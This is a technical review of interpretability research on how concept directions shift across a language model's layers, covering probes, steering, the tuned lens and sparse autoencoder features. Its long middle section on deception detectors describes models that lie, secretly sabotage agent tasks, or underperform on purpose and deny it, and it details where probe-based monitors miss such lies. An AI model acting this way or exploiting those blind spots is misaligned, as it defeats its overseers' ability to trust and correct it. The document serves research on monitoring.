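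To test transfer, the researchers applied each layer's probe to every other layer's activations and correlated the predictions with the measured utilities. Among layers from about 26 onwards, a probe trained on one layer did nearly as well on another as that layer's own probe. Probes transferred poorly between early and late layers, in both directions.

So within the late family, a turn of up to 60 degrees lowered the correlation only a little. Part of the turn may have been in dimensions along which the activations hardly vary, which is how Tsatsos explained his rotated safety probes. Correlation is also a lenient test, because it ignores scale and offset. A probe taken from another layer could rank the tasks correctly and still give every task the wrong utility, so a detector with a fixed alarm threshold would need a new threshold at the new layer.

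Two other results from the same paper show that a cosine between probes is hard to interpret without a transfer test. At layer 32, probes trained while the model played different characters had a mean cosine of only 0.09, yet a probe trained on one character predicted another's utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44. When the researchers refitted the layer-32 probe without one of its five sources of tasks, its cosine with the original fell to as little as 0.705, an angle of about 45 degrees, which is at least as large as some of the drift between layers in the late family.

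The paper concludes that the preference vector is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network, but that range, layers 26 to 59, makes up only 55% of the depth. It is also unclear whether the early probes detect the same preference in different coordinates or something else that predicts it, such as the topic.

One experiment makes the second possibility plausible. The researchers removed the probe's direction from the layer-32 activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted the utilities of ordinary test tasks almost as well as the old one, but did badly on topics missing from its training data. A probe can evidently score well on ordinary test tasks by recognising topics. The correlation of 0.6 at layer 2 could also come from recognising topics, and testing the early probes on unseen topics would show whether it does.

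### Steering works at different layers from reading

To steer the model, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. At layer 23, with a vector 6% as long as a typical activation, the chance of choosing the favoured task was about 1% or about 99%, depending on the vector's sign. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

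Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, just before the late family begins. It stopped working above layer 35, so it failed through most of the range where the direction is stable and easy to read. The sweep steered each layer with its own probe's direction, so it doesn't show whether one fixed direction would have worked at several layers.

A second intervention suggests why late steering fails. The researchers ran the same two tasks in both orders and copied the end-of-turn activation from one run into the other, which should change the answer if that activation held the model's choice. Copying a single layer's activation flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, but almost none at layer 35. By then the rest of the network has apparently already used the information. It stays readable for another 24 layers, but editing it there makes no difference.

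| Operation on Gemma-3-27B | Layers where it worked best |
|---|---|
| Fitting a new probe | 26–35 |
| Borrowing a probe from another layer | 26–59 |
| Adding the layer's own probe direction to the task tokens | 17–26 |
| Copying the end-of-turn activation from another run | 28–34 |

Removing the direction left 98% to 99% of the model's choices unchanged, even at layer 23, so the model largely doesn't need it. The researchers favor the explanation that each choice depends on many directions at once. They also say that one dimension out of 5,376 may be too little to matter, but that is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing a random direction changed 4% to 25% of choices. They claim only that a direction with these properties exists, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

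The link between reading preferences and steering choices did not hold in a second model. The probe was more accurate on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma (0.946 against 0.874 at the layers compared), but steering moved Qwen's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on the same scale for Gemma. The Qwen pilot used ten pairs of tasks, so it could have missed a modest effect but is unlikely to have missed one as large as Gemma's.

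### Risk-taking directions turn faster

Gemma's late family of directions looks unusually steady compared with the risk-taking directions that Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) extracted from four smaller models with 28 to 34 layers in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built these steering vectors in nine ways. Some came from instructions to take risks in a card or balloon game, some from the model's own choices in those games, and others from descriptions of adventurous or cautious people.

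For almost all of these vectors, the absolute cosine between versions two layers apart was about 0.5, and between versions eight layers apart it was near chance. Two layers in these models are about the same fraction of the depth as three layers in Gemma, where neighbouring probes in the late family had cosines of 0.8 or more.

The exception was a vector built by telling the model to adopt a bold or a cautious personality. Versions of it taken 14 to 16 layers apart still had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5. It was also the only one of the nine vectors built by averaging activations over the model's own generated responses, so the similarity might come from the averaging as much as from the concept.

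The contrast with Gemma is less sharp than it looks from the numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues measured only a band of layers around the middle of each network, which is roughly where Gemma's probes change from one family to the other. The Gemma probe was also trained on 4,000 tasks, while some of the risk vectors came from 32 examples on each side. Noisier estimates lower a cosine, but noise alone would not explain why it falls steadily with the distance between layers.

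The directions did keep the same relationship to one another across layers. At every depth tested, the vectors that changed what a model reported about its appetite for risk were nearly at right angles to those that changed how it played. In a regression on all the cosines between methods' vectors, the kinds of method being compared explained 60% of the variation. Depth explained another 4.5%, and the choice of model another 0.6%.

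This is possible because directions can rotate together. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8 and the next few layers apply the same 90-degree rotation to both, each ends up at right angles to its original direction, but their cosine with each other is still 0.8. Researchers therefore have to compare such directions within each layer and then average the cosines. Averaging each direction over the layers first combines vectors that point in very different directions, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that the results of the two procedures differed by a factor of about eight.

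Stable right angles between directions are weak evidence on their own, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular at any layer. The continued alignment of related methods is stronger evidence. Their cosines rose over the first half of the network and then levelled off, whereas rotating all the directions together would have left the cosines unchanged. There is also causal evidence, since removing everything the game-playing vectors shared with the self-report vectors left 92% to 97% of their effect on play. An auditor could rely on the conclusion that self-report and behaviour have separate directions in these models at any of the layers tested, but would have to extract the directions again at each layer.

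### How Henry's survey cuts up the network

Henry's survey of 493 concept-model pairs is the broadest evidence that a concept's direction changes across layers. It found a mean cosine similarity of 0.285 between the directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers where a concept forms, though that number depends heavily on where each stretch begins and ends.

Henry calls such a stretch a concept allocation zone. To find the zones, he computes a separation score at each layer from about 250 pairs of passages, one expressing the concept and one not:

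S = (distance between the two classes' average activations) / (typical spread within a class)

He plots S against depth, finds its peaks, and divides the network into zones at the low points between them. The zones cover every layer, so for the 113 of 493 pairs with only one zone, "entry to exit" meant the first layer to the last.

This definition favours a low cosine because wide zones give the direction more room to turn. Across zones, the cosine fell as width rose (correlation −0.53). A different rule for merging peaks would change the average even if the models stayed the same. The average also depends on the weighting, and is 0.342 when every zone counts equally instead of every pair.

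The cuts also fall where the concept is hardest to detect and the estimated direction is noisiest. Henry reads each passage of 150 to 350 tokens at its last token, and at the first layer little information from the rest of the passage can have reached that token. He checked for noise at the peak of the separation score, where directions estimated from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.97. The cosine is probably lower at the entry layer, so noise may explain more of the turning than the 0.97 implies. For Gemma-2-2B, it was only 0.76 even at the peak.

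Henry acknowledges these problems and offers a measure that depends less on the segmentation, the largest turn between two adjacent layers in each pair. The cosine across that step averaged 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees, and was almost unrelated to the width of the zones. The largest turn overstates the typical one, but a turn that size within a single layer is hard to attribute to the segmentation. The directions also keep turning after a zone ends. When the network had another layer after the zone, the cosine between the zone's last direction and the next layer's averaged 0.828.

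So the direction does turn, but the 0.285 figure doesn't apply to other models or concepts. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B. A single start-to-end figure also can't distinguish a steady turn from one switch between two stable blocks. In the full matrix for Gemma-3-27B, the cosine is near zero for a zone running from layer 2 to layer 59 and at least 0.5 for one running from layer 29 to layer 59.

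### A fixed direction that still steered

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Shi studied how Qwen2.5-7B responds to moral questions that appeal either to a rule or to an action's outcomes. Shi used a probe at layer 10 of 28 to get a direction that separates the two framings, then added that same direction at each layer from 6 to 15 and measured the change in the odds of the model calling the action acceptable. At all ten layers, the change differed between rule-framed and outcome-framed questions (p < 0.0001).

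Unlike the Gemma steering sweep, this experiment tests one fixed direction. It also uses one of the four models in which Kocielnik and colleagues found that risk directions turn quickly from layer to layer. But all ten layers are within five layers of the source, and the risk directions reached chance level only at a distance of about eight. The two studies also tested different concepts, so their results don't contradict each other.

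Shi stopped at layer 15 because the separation between the two framings, which peaked at layer 10, had fallen by more than four-fifths by then. Shi argues that steering where the direction carries little signal would not test the robustness of the result. This is a reasonable way to check whether layer 10 was a lucky pick, but it omits the layers that would be most useful for finding where a direction stops working.

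Only part of the effect was specific to the concept, because pushing this model in any direction changes its answers to some degree. In a comparison at a lower strength, Shi's direction shifted the log-odds by 1.72 on average, while two random directions of equal length shifted them by 0.78 and 0.64.

### Why steering can outlast the model's own code

A direction can keep steering at layers where the model represents the concept differently, because the residual stream carries an added vector forward. Suppose a researcher adds αv after layer m. The difference this makes to the activation at a later layer n is

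αv + (changes in what layers m+1 to n write)

The first term stays in the residual stream by default, so any component after layer m that is sensitive to v will respond to it, even if layer m itself does not represent the concept along v.

In the earlier toy model, a later layer adds a copy of the concept, three times as strong, along a third axis. If that is layer 12, the direction is (1, 0, 0) at layer 10, and a direction refitted at layer 15 is (1, 0, 3) divided by its length.

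If a researcher adds (2, 0, 0) at layer 8, the residual stream carries it to layer 12. Layer 12 copies it as it would copy the model's own signal, so the total change becomes (2, 0, 6). A later component then reads a change of 6.3 along the new direction. If the researcher adds the same vector at layer 15 instead, layer 12 has already run, so the change stays at (2, 0, 0) and the same component reads only 0.63.

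On this account, a fixed direction should keep more of its effect when researchers move it to an earlier layer than to a later one. This easily explains Shi's results at layers 6 to 9, since the vector carries forward to layer 10 intact. For the results at layers 11 to 15, some later component must still respond to the original direction, at least weakly. A p-value doesn't measure how strong that response is, because an effect a tenth as large can also be significant if it is consistent.

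The account also explains why a direction taken from an earlier layer can work for steering at a later layer even when it works poorly as a probe there. Later layers may write unrelated information along that direction, which adds noise to the probe's scores. Steering can overcome the same noise with a larger vector.

Henry describes a small steering experiment consistent with this, on sentiment in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. In shallow and middle zones, a single fixed direction was the stronger intervention at one point. In deep zones it had almost no effect, while a series of directions that followed the concept's changing direction from layer to layer had the largest effect of all. The experiment tested one concept in one model, and nobody had separately confirmed that the text stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

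Two vectors can point in different directions and still have the same effect on behaviour. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3 12B to mention hints in its prompt. An early-layer vector built on one set of questions also worked on other sets, although it did not align with the vectors built on those sets. Steering successfully at a new layer is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the same direction there.

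### The tuned lens as a remedy

If directions turn with depth, one remedy is to translate every layer into a common set of coordinates. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues does this, using the coordinates of the final layer. If A and a are the learned matrix and offset for some layer, a probe w trained in the final coordinates gives the translated version of an activation h the score

w·(Ah + a) = (Aᵀw)·h + w·a

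The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the original activation, with direction Aᵀw. The lens therefore turns one probe into a suitable probe for each layer without new labeling.

Most of the resources the lens requires go into its maps. For Gemma-3-27B, each matrix would have 5,376² entries, about 29 million, and a set for all 62 layers would have about 1.8 billion. A new preference probe needs only 5,376 weights and a constant, so refitting takes far fewer resources for a single concept when labels are available. The lens makes more sense when there are many concepts to follow or few labels. A network trained from a new seed would need a new set of maps.

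The maps are trained to reproduce the model's final next-token predictions from a middle layer, and this training does little to preserve information that doesn't affect the next token. A safety-relevant property could be readable at layer 20 and be lost when the map is applied. Henry makes a related objection that the lens decodes activations into vocabulary whatever the concept, so it can't show where a particular concept's direction stops changing from layer to layer.

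A successful translation also supports a weaker claim than a successful transfer. It shows that the concept's direction is the same up to a learned linear map, and Yao and colleagues want researchers to state openly which maps they allow. The translated probe can't extract more than the best linear probe at that layer, so a lens would not raise that limit for Gemma's early layers, though it could help explain them. If the late preference probe worked on translated activations from layer 8, including on topics it had never seen, that would be good evidence that the early layers represent the same preference in different coordinates. If it failed, the early probes might be picking up something else, or the lens might have discarded the preference. Telling which would require testing a refitted probe on unseen topics.

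## Deception detectors and the layer they read

A developer who wants to know when a model is deceiving its users can train a probe to detect deception and run it on every conversation. The direction that represents a concept changes from layer to layer, so most of these probes read a single layer, which the developer has to choose.

A deception detector's result can depend on which layer it reads. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested three versions of Mistral 7B with a probe for intent, which reads the last token of the prompt before the model writes anything. The probe flagged the base version 100% of the time at layers 10 and 12 but never at layer 11. Each layer's probe had been at least 89% accurate on its calibration data, so calibration accuracy did not predict this disagreement.

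The scores behind these verdicts were more stable than the verdicts. The three versions ranked in the same order at every layer from 10 to 15. At layer 11, all three scores rose by between 0.6 and 1.2, which put the base version above the alarm threshold. A monitor can therefore rank models consistently at neighbouring layers but raise the alarm at only some of those layers.

### Training the probe and choosing its layer

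Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use a common recipe:

1. Take about 200 short factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert each statement as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Record one layer's activations over the reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't tell whether the statement turns out to be true.
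4. Train a logistic regression to predict which instruction came first.

The reply is identical in both cases, so the probe can use only the difference the instruction made to the activations. To score a new reply, the researchers average over its tokens.

Researchers usually choose the layer by sweeping over many, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* did for Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, the selection rule picked layer 12, but the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so the sweep gave almost no reason to prefer layer 12 to layer 18.

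At layer 12, the best probe scored 0.992 on an outside test where honest and deceptive examples differed only in the system prompt, as in the training data. It scored only 0.706 on another outside test, where the replies themselves differed. The study ran these tests only at layer 12, so a probe at another layer on the plateau might have scored higher on the second test.

AUROC also doesn't show how well a probe performs at the strict thresholds monitors need. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Probes at two layers with nearly equal AUROCs could therefore catch very different shares of deceptive runs at such a threshold.

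### Accuracy by depth under honest and deceptive instructions

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether factual statements were true, under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Both models followed the instructions. Llama's answers on simple affirmative statements were right 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

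At each layer, the researchers trained probes to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for, using the activation just before the answer. One was a logistic regression. The other, TTPD, separates a general truth direction from a direction that depends on whether the statement contains a "not". These are TTPD's accuracies in percent:

| Layer | Llama, honest | Llama, deceptive | Gemma, honest | Gemma, deceptive |
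|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.9 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 48.4 |
| 12 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| 16 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.5 |
| 24 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| 28 | 81.4 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| 32 | 81.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 74.6 |

Long and colleagues put the peaks near layer 14 for Llama and layer 21 for Gemma. In their full tables, TTPD's highest values come slightly later, at layers 15 to 17 for Llama and 24 to 26 for Gemma. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the steep rise ends about halfway through each network. Past that point, the choice of layer matters little for Llama.

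The choice of layer matters more for Gemma. Between layers 24 and 32, TTPD's accuracy fell by more than 12 points under the deceptive instruction but hardly changed under the honest one. A developer who tested the layers with only honest prompts would have no reason to avoid layer 32. The drop may be specific to TTPD, though, because logistic regression showed none between those layers. The logistic regression scores varied by about 7 points from one training split to another.

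These curves don't show how well a probe detects lying. The deceptive instruction reverses the required answer, and Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction. A probe could therefore score well by reading whether the statement is true and reversing the result, or by reading the answer the model is about to give. Long and colleagues favour the first explanation, in which the model keeps the facts and changes its answer late. Training a probe under the honest instruction and testing it under the deceptive one would help distinguish the two explanations, since a truth probe would predict the wrong answer most of the time.

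Context can change the truth direction too. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between the truth direction for a statement alone and the truth direction for the same statement with a relevant document, in four models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but they never coincided. When the document contradicted what the model had learned in training, the angle grew again in the later layers of three models. A probe trained on bare statements should therefore be most likely to work on longer conversations at a middle layer, even if later layers do equally well on bare statements.

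### A different kind of lie can reverse the probe

Other studies have put the best depth elsewhere. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) had six Qwen-based models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. The detectors' accuracy at telling the arguments apart started near chance, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. Detectors in the benchmark Liars' Bench read activations 20% of the way through the network.

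Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared these two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained the probes on labelled honest and deceptive replies, including 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench:

- In Convincing Game, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
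- In Gender Secret, it denies knowing the user's gender.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, it picks a wrong answer to a question about dangerous technology.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

The table gives AUROCs for the ordinary logistic probe and for a refitted probe, which was trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

| Test set | Ordinary, 20% depth | Ordinary, 66% depth | Refitted, 20% depth | Refitted, 66% depth |
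|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two sets and much worse for the third, where the AUROC was 0.31, compared with 0.64 at the shallower layer. Reversing the scores would turn 0.31 into 0.69, so the deeper probe separated the lies at least as well but ranked them backwards. Moustafa and colleagues suggest instead that deeper layers may lose the surface features that reveal lies told under harmful prompts. However, their refitted probe did better at the deeper layer, so the information was still there.

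More elaborate probes didn't solve this. The study tested seven types, including one that fits a quadratic boundary and one that reads the model's activations after a question about whether it had just been deceptive. On Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, every probe except the refitted one scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at the deeper layer. Changing the type of lie in the training data helped, but the best type depended on the depth. For Harm-Pressure Choice, it was fabrication at 20% depth and omission at 66%. Training on all three types together never gave the best result. These results come from one model at two depths, without significance tests.

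Natarajan and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6%, and the layer only 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%.

But the Gemma probes came only from layers 20, 25 and 31, which are all on or near the plateau in Long and colleagues' curve for the same model. Including layer 8 would surely have raised the share due to layer. An overall share can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of lie. Averaged over the four test sets, the score of Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe fell by 0.025, from 0.485 at the shallower depth to 0.460 at the deeper one, but its score on one set fell by 0.33.

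### Reading six depths at once

If the best layer for detection depends on the lie, a monitor could read several layers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes that read six layers, at relative depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. They trained the probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false.

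Their simplest design trains a separate linear probe at each depth. The researchers add a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fill in the answer "No." and then "Yes." For an agent that has secretly sabotaged its task, "No." is the lie. With s(ℓ) for the probe's score at layer ℓ and σ for the function that turns it into a probability, the combined score is

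average over the six layers of [σ(s(ℓ) with "No.") − σ(s(ℓ) with "Yes.")]

The subtraction removes anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally. The rule drops a layer if its probe barely learned from the training data, but every final probe kept all six layers. A second design replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two designs read the six layers jointly, along with every token of the last exchange. EFC summarises how the activations vary together across tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer.

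On SHADE-Arena, where agents pursue a hidden task alongside the one the user set, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agents' actions. On BashArena, a similar test, the best probe scored 0.980 and the best monitor 0.976. The advantage was larger when the threshold was strict enough to limit false alarms to 1% of steps. At that threshold, EFC flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen3.5-397B's sabotage than the monitor Kimi K3 did.

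The main results don't include the best single layer as a baseline, so they don't show that combining layers helped. The closest comparison is on the validation data for Qwen3.5-397B, where the six single-layer linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925 and the joint probes reached 0.998 (axial) and 0.997 (EFC). But the best single layer would be a stronger baseline than that average. The joint probes also read more tokens and had more than a hundred times as many parameters, so the extra layers may account for little of the gap.

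How much averaging can help depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes. Suppose k layers separate lies from honest answers equally well, with normally distributed errors that have a correlation of ρ between any two layers. Averaging their scores multiplies the separation, measured in standard deviations, by

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Averaging the scores from six layers that each have an AUROC of 0.925 gives 0.970 if the correlation between layers is 0.5, but only 0.934 if it is 0.9. High correlations are likely because the layers share a residual stream. Averaging also can't fix a probe that scores lies as less deceptive than honest answers at every depth, as Moustafa and colleagues' probe did on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report.

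Reading six layers means the developer doesn't have to choose just one. The design of the probe mattered most when the monitored agent was Kimi K3. The joint probes scored 0.98 on SHADE-Arena for that model, while the linear ensemble, which reads the same six layers, scored 0.89. On the other large models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of one another.

### The best layer for detection and the best for steering

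A developer might also want to steer a model away from the behaviour that a probe detects. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* chose layers for the two jobs separately:

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 19 | 6–10 |

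The match between the best layers for detecting and steering deception means little, because detection worked almost perfectly from layer 11 to layer 20. For the other two behaviours, steering worked best at least nine layers before the layer where detection worked best. Steering Gemma's preferences also worked at earlier layers than those where the preferences were easiest to read.

The test itself may favour early layers. The model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered YES or NO to whether the behaviour was present. The researchers steered only the transcript's tokens and measured how far this moved the answer towards the one the model gives for a transcript with the behaviour. Attention has to carry the change from those tokens to the position of the answer, so steering at layers after that transfer comes too late to affect the answer. A probe at the transcript's tokens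 doesn't have this limit.

Steering can also change how the model judges a transcript without changing its own behaviour much. On real conversations from outside the training data, the strongest steering for high stakes moved the YES-or-NO answer by 1.34 times the gap between the two kinds of transcript. An AI judge's rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. Deception ratings on one outside test moved by at most 1.4 points. The study steered only examples that lacked the behaviour, so the layers in the table may not be the best ones for suppressing it.

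### Wrong layer, wrong examples or several kinds of deception

A probe may miss lies because its layer lacks the information, because its training examples were too narrow, or because deception is several properties that no single direction covers. Each of these would lower the probe's score on a new test set. The evidence so far can rule out only the first explanation, and only in particular cases.

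Refitting a probe at the same layer with examples from the new dataset tests whether the layer was the reason it failed. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe averaged an AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets, but probes trained within each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. Moustafa and colleagues' results on Gender Secret allow a cleaner comparison, because one of their ordinary probes differed from the refitted probe only in its training data. Both read the same follow-up tokens at 66% depth, where the ordinary probe scored 0.29 and the refitted one 1.00. The layer was not the problem in these cases. But a refitted probe may rely on incidental differences in wording, so its success doesn't show that the layer represents deception as such.

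It is harder to tell whether the training examples are too narrow or whether there are several kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each. The best single probe from all their instructions averaged 0.721, while choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset gave 0.797. Choosing probes using the test data inflates the second figure, but some of the gain was not due to chance, since the probe that performed best on one half of a dataset also performed best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

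They conclude that deception takes several forms and that developers should match probes to the kinds of lies that worry them most. This is plausible, but each probe was trained on a single pair of instructions, so narrow training could also explain why none worked everywhere. The kinds of lies also overlapped, as six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave closely correlated scores. On synthetic tests, a probe ranked among the top three for its own kind of lie in only half the cases.

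Boxo and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process until accuracy fell to chance. This took from 20 rounds to nearly 100 in models of 3 billion parameters or more. The number of rounds doesn't show that the models represent several kinds of deception, because a network can store one property along many directions. To show that there are several kinds, researchers would need to find that different lies separate along different directions.

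*Telling FIBS* trained its probes on a broad range of examples, and its results suggest that many of the earlier failures came from training on narrow ones. The probes also worked on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, a kind of lie that the text alone can't reveal. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of eight such models. Still, the added question turns very different kinds of misconduct into the same act, a false answer about what the model has just done. One direction might be enough to detect those answers even if the original lies had little in common.

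A probe can score poorly because honest responses were labeled as deceptive. The lowest AUROC, 0.63, came from a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny doing so. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the underperformance earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming, so its denial would not be a lie.

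## Sparse autoencoder features followed from one layer to the next

Unlike a probe, which can only detect a property that researchers chose and labelled beforehand, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features without labels. Researchers then work out what each feature represents from the text that activates it. Each SAE normally covers a single layer, so to follow a feature to the next layer, researchers have to search that layer's SAE for a counterpart, and the result depends heavily on the search method.

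### Pairing by firing, by direction and by SAE Match

One way to match features across layers is to compare when they fire, meaning when their activation passes some threshold. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. Suppose a layer-12 feature fires on 100 tokens, a layer-13 feature on 150, and both on 90. Their Jaccard similarity is 90/160, or 0.56. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) adds two one-sided measures. Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does (90/100), and necessity is how often the earlier one fires when the later one does (90/150). In this example, the later feature is probably a broader version of the earlier one.

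Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation. Researchers can match features without using any text by finding the decoder vector at the next layer with the highest cosine similarity. This assumes that the layer in between doesn't change the direction. Choosing the best of many candidates also raises the cosine expected by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions (the sizes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model), the best match would have a cosine of about 0.08, four times the typical value.

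SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pairs all the features of two layers at once. In the SAEs they used, each feature i has a threshold θᵢ below which the encoder sets it to zero. They multiply the feature's decoder vector dᵢ by this threshold, so that the vector reflects the size of the activations at its layer. They then look for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

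Σᵢ ‖θᵢdᵢ − θ′_π(i) d′_π(i)‖²

where the primes mark the second layer. If the decoder vectors have unit length, the squared lengths add up to the same total under every pairing. Minimising the distance therefore amounts to maximising

Σᵢ θᵢ θ′_π(i) cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

SAE Match is a form of cosine matching that gives more weight to features with high thresholds and pairs each feature exactly once. The full version also compares encoder weights, but comparing decoder weights alone worked about as well.

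Neither refinement is likely to help much. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested both in a follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They found that rescaling by thresholds had almost no effect on which features were paired between layers 14 and 15. Matching each feature to the one with the most similar decoder vector predicted the next layer's activations better than one-to-one pairing did. A one-to-one pairing can't represent a feature that splits in two, and it assigns a partner even to a feature that has no counterpart in the next layer.

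### Features passed on, combined and specialised in GPT-2

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, with a public SAE of 24,576 features at each layer. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a feature at the next layer. By this strict standard, more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart, and the share rose to about 80% in later layers.

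One feature that did pass through responds to panic:

| Layer | Automatic label (shortened) | Correlation with the next layer's feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | Intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2 | The word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | Fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4 | Urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5 | The concept of panic | 0.96 |

Strong correlations between neighbouring layers do not guarantee a strong correlation between the two ends of a chain. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred lists of activations, and these angles can add up from link to link. The five links from layer 0 to layer 5 correspond to angles of 14, 8, 8, 8 and 11 degrees. In the worst case these total about 50 degrees, which guarantees a correlation of only about 0.64 between the ends. Five links exactly at the 0.95 cut-off would not guarantee even a positive correlation. The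 worst case is unlikely for the panic feature, but a long chain needs a direct comparison of its ends.

Other features seemed to combine earlier ones. A layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 features also fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones (necessity of at least 0.999 for each). Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate, but the necessity values don't show that the two layer-1 features together are enough to activate the Estonia feature. The values would be the same if both also fired on "Latvia" while the Estonia feature stayed off.

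Some features became more specific in later layers. A feature at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responded only to "evidence" in court.

A feature with no counterpart in the next layer's SAE may still be present in that layer if the SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much of the activation that the SAE could not reconstruct lay along the feature's direction from the earlier layer. They found no trace of the missing features and suggest that these had split or merged. They would also have found no trace if the model had kept the information but represented it along a different direction.

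They also removed features from the activations to test for causal links. The correlation between two features only weakly predicted how much removing one would change the other, so their map mostly shows which features activate together.

### Where matching breaks down in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. A language model compared the automatic labels of paired features and rated each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Almost no pairs were rated the same before layer 10, but the share rose after that. Features traced from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed noticeably similar for about five layers.

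In GPT-2 the trend with depth was the opposite, with fewer features passed on in later layers. But one of the two studies compared features by their firing and the other by their labels. Paired features in Gemma's early layers sometimes fired together even though their labels disagreed.

Some of the trouble matching features in the early layers came from the SAEs. L0 (the average number of active features) fell from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rose to 125 at layer 4. From layer 5 to layer 24 it stayed between 68 and 83. A dictionary that uses 59 features to describe an activation can't closely match one that uses 141. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even L0, the paired features predicted the next layer's activations much better. From the first result alone, a researcher might have concluded that Gemma reorganises its concepts around layer 10.

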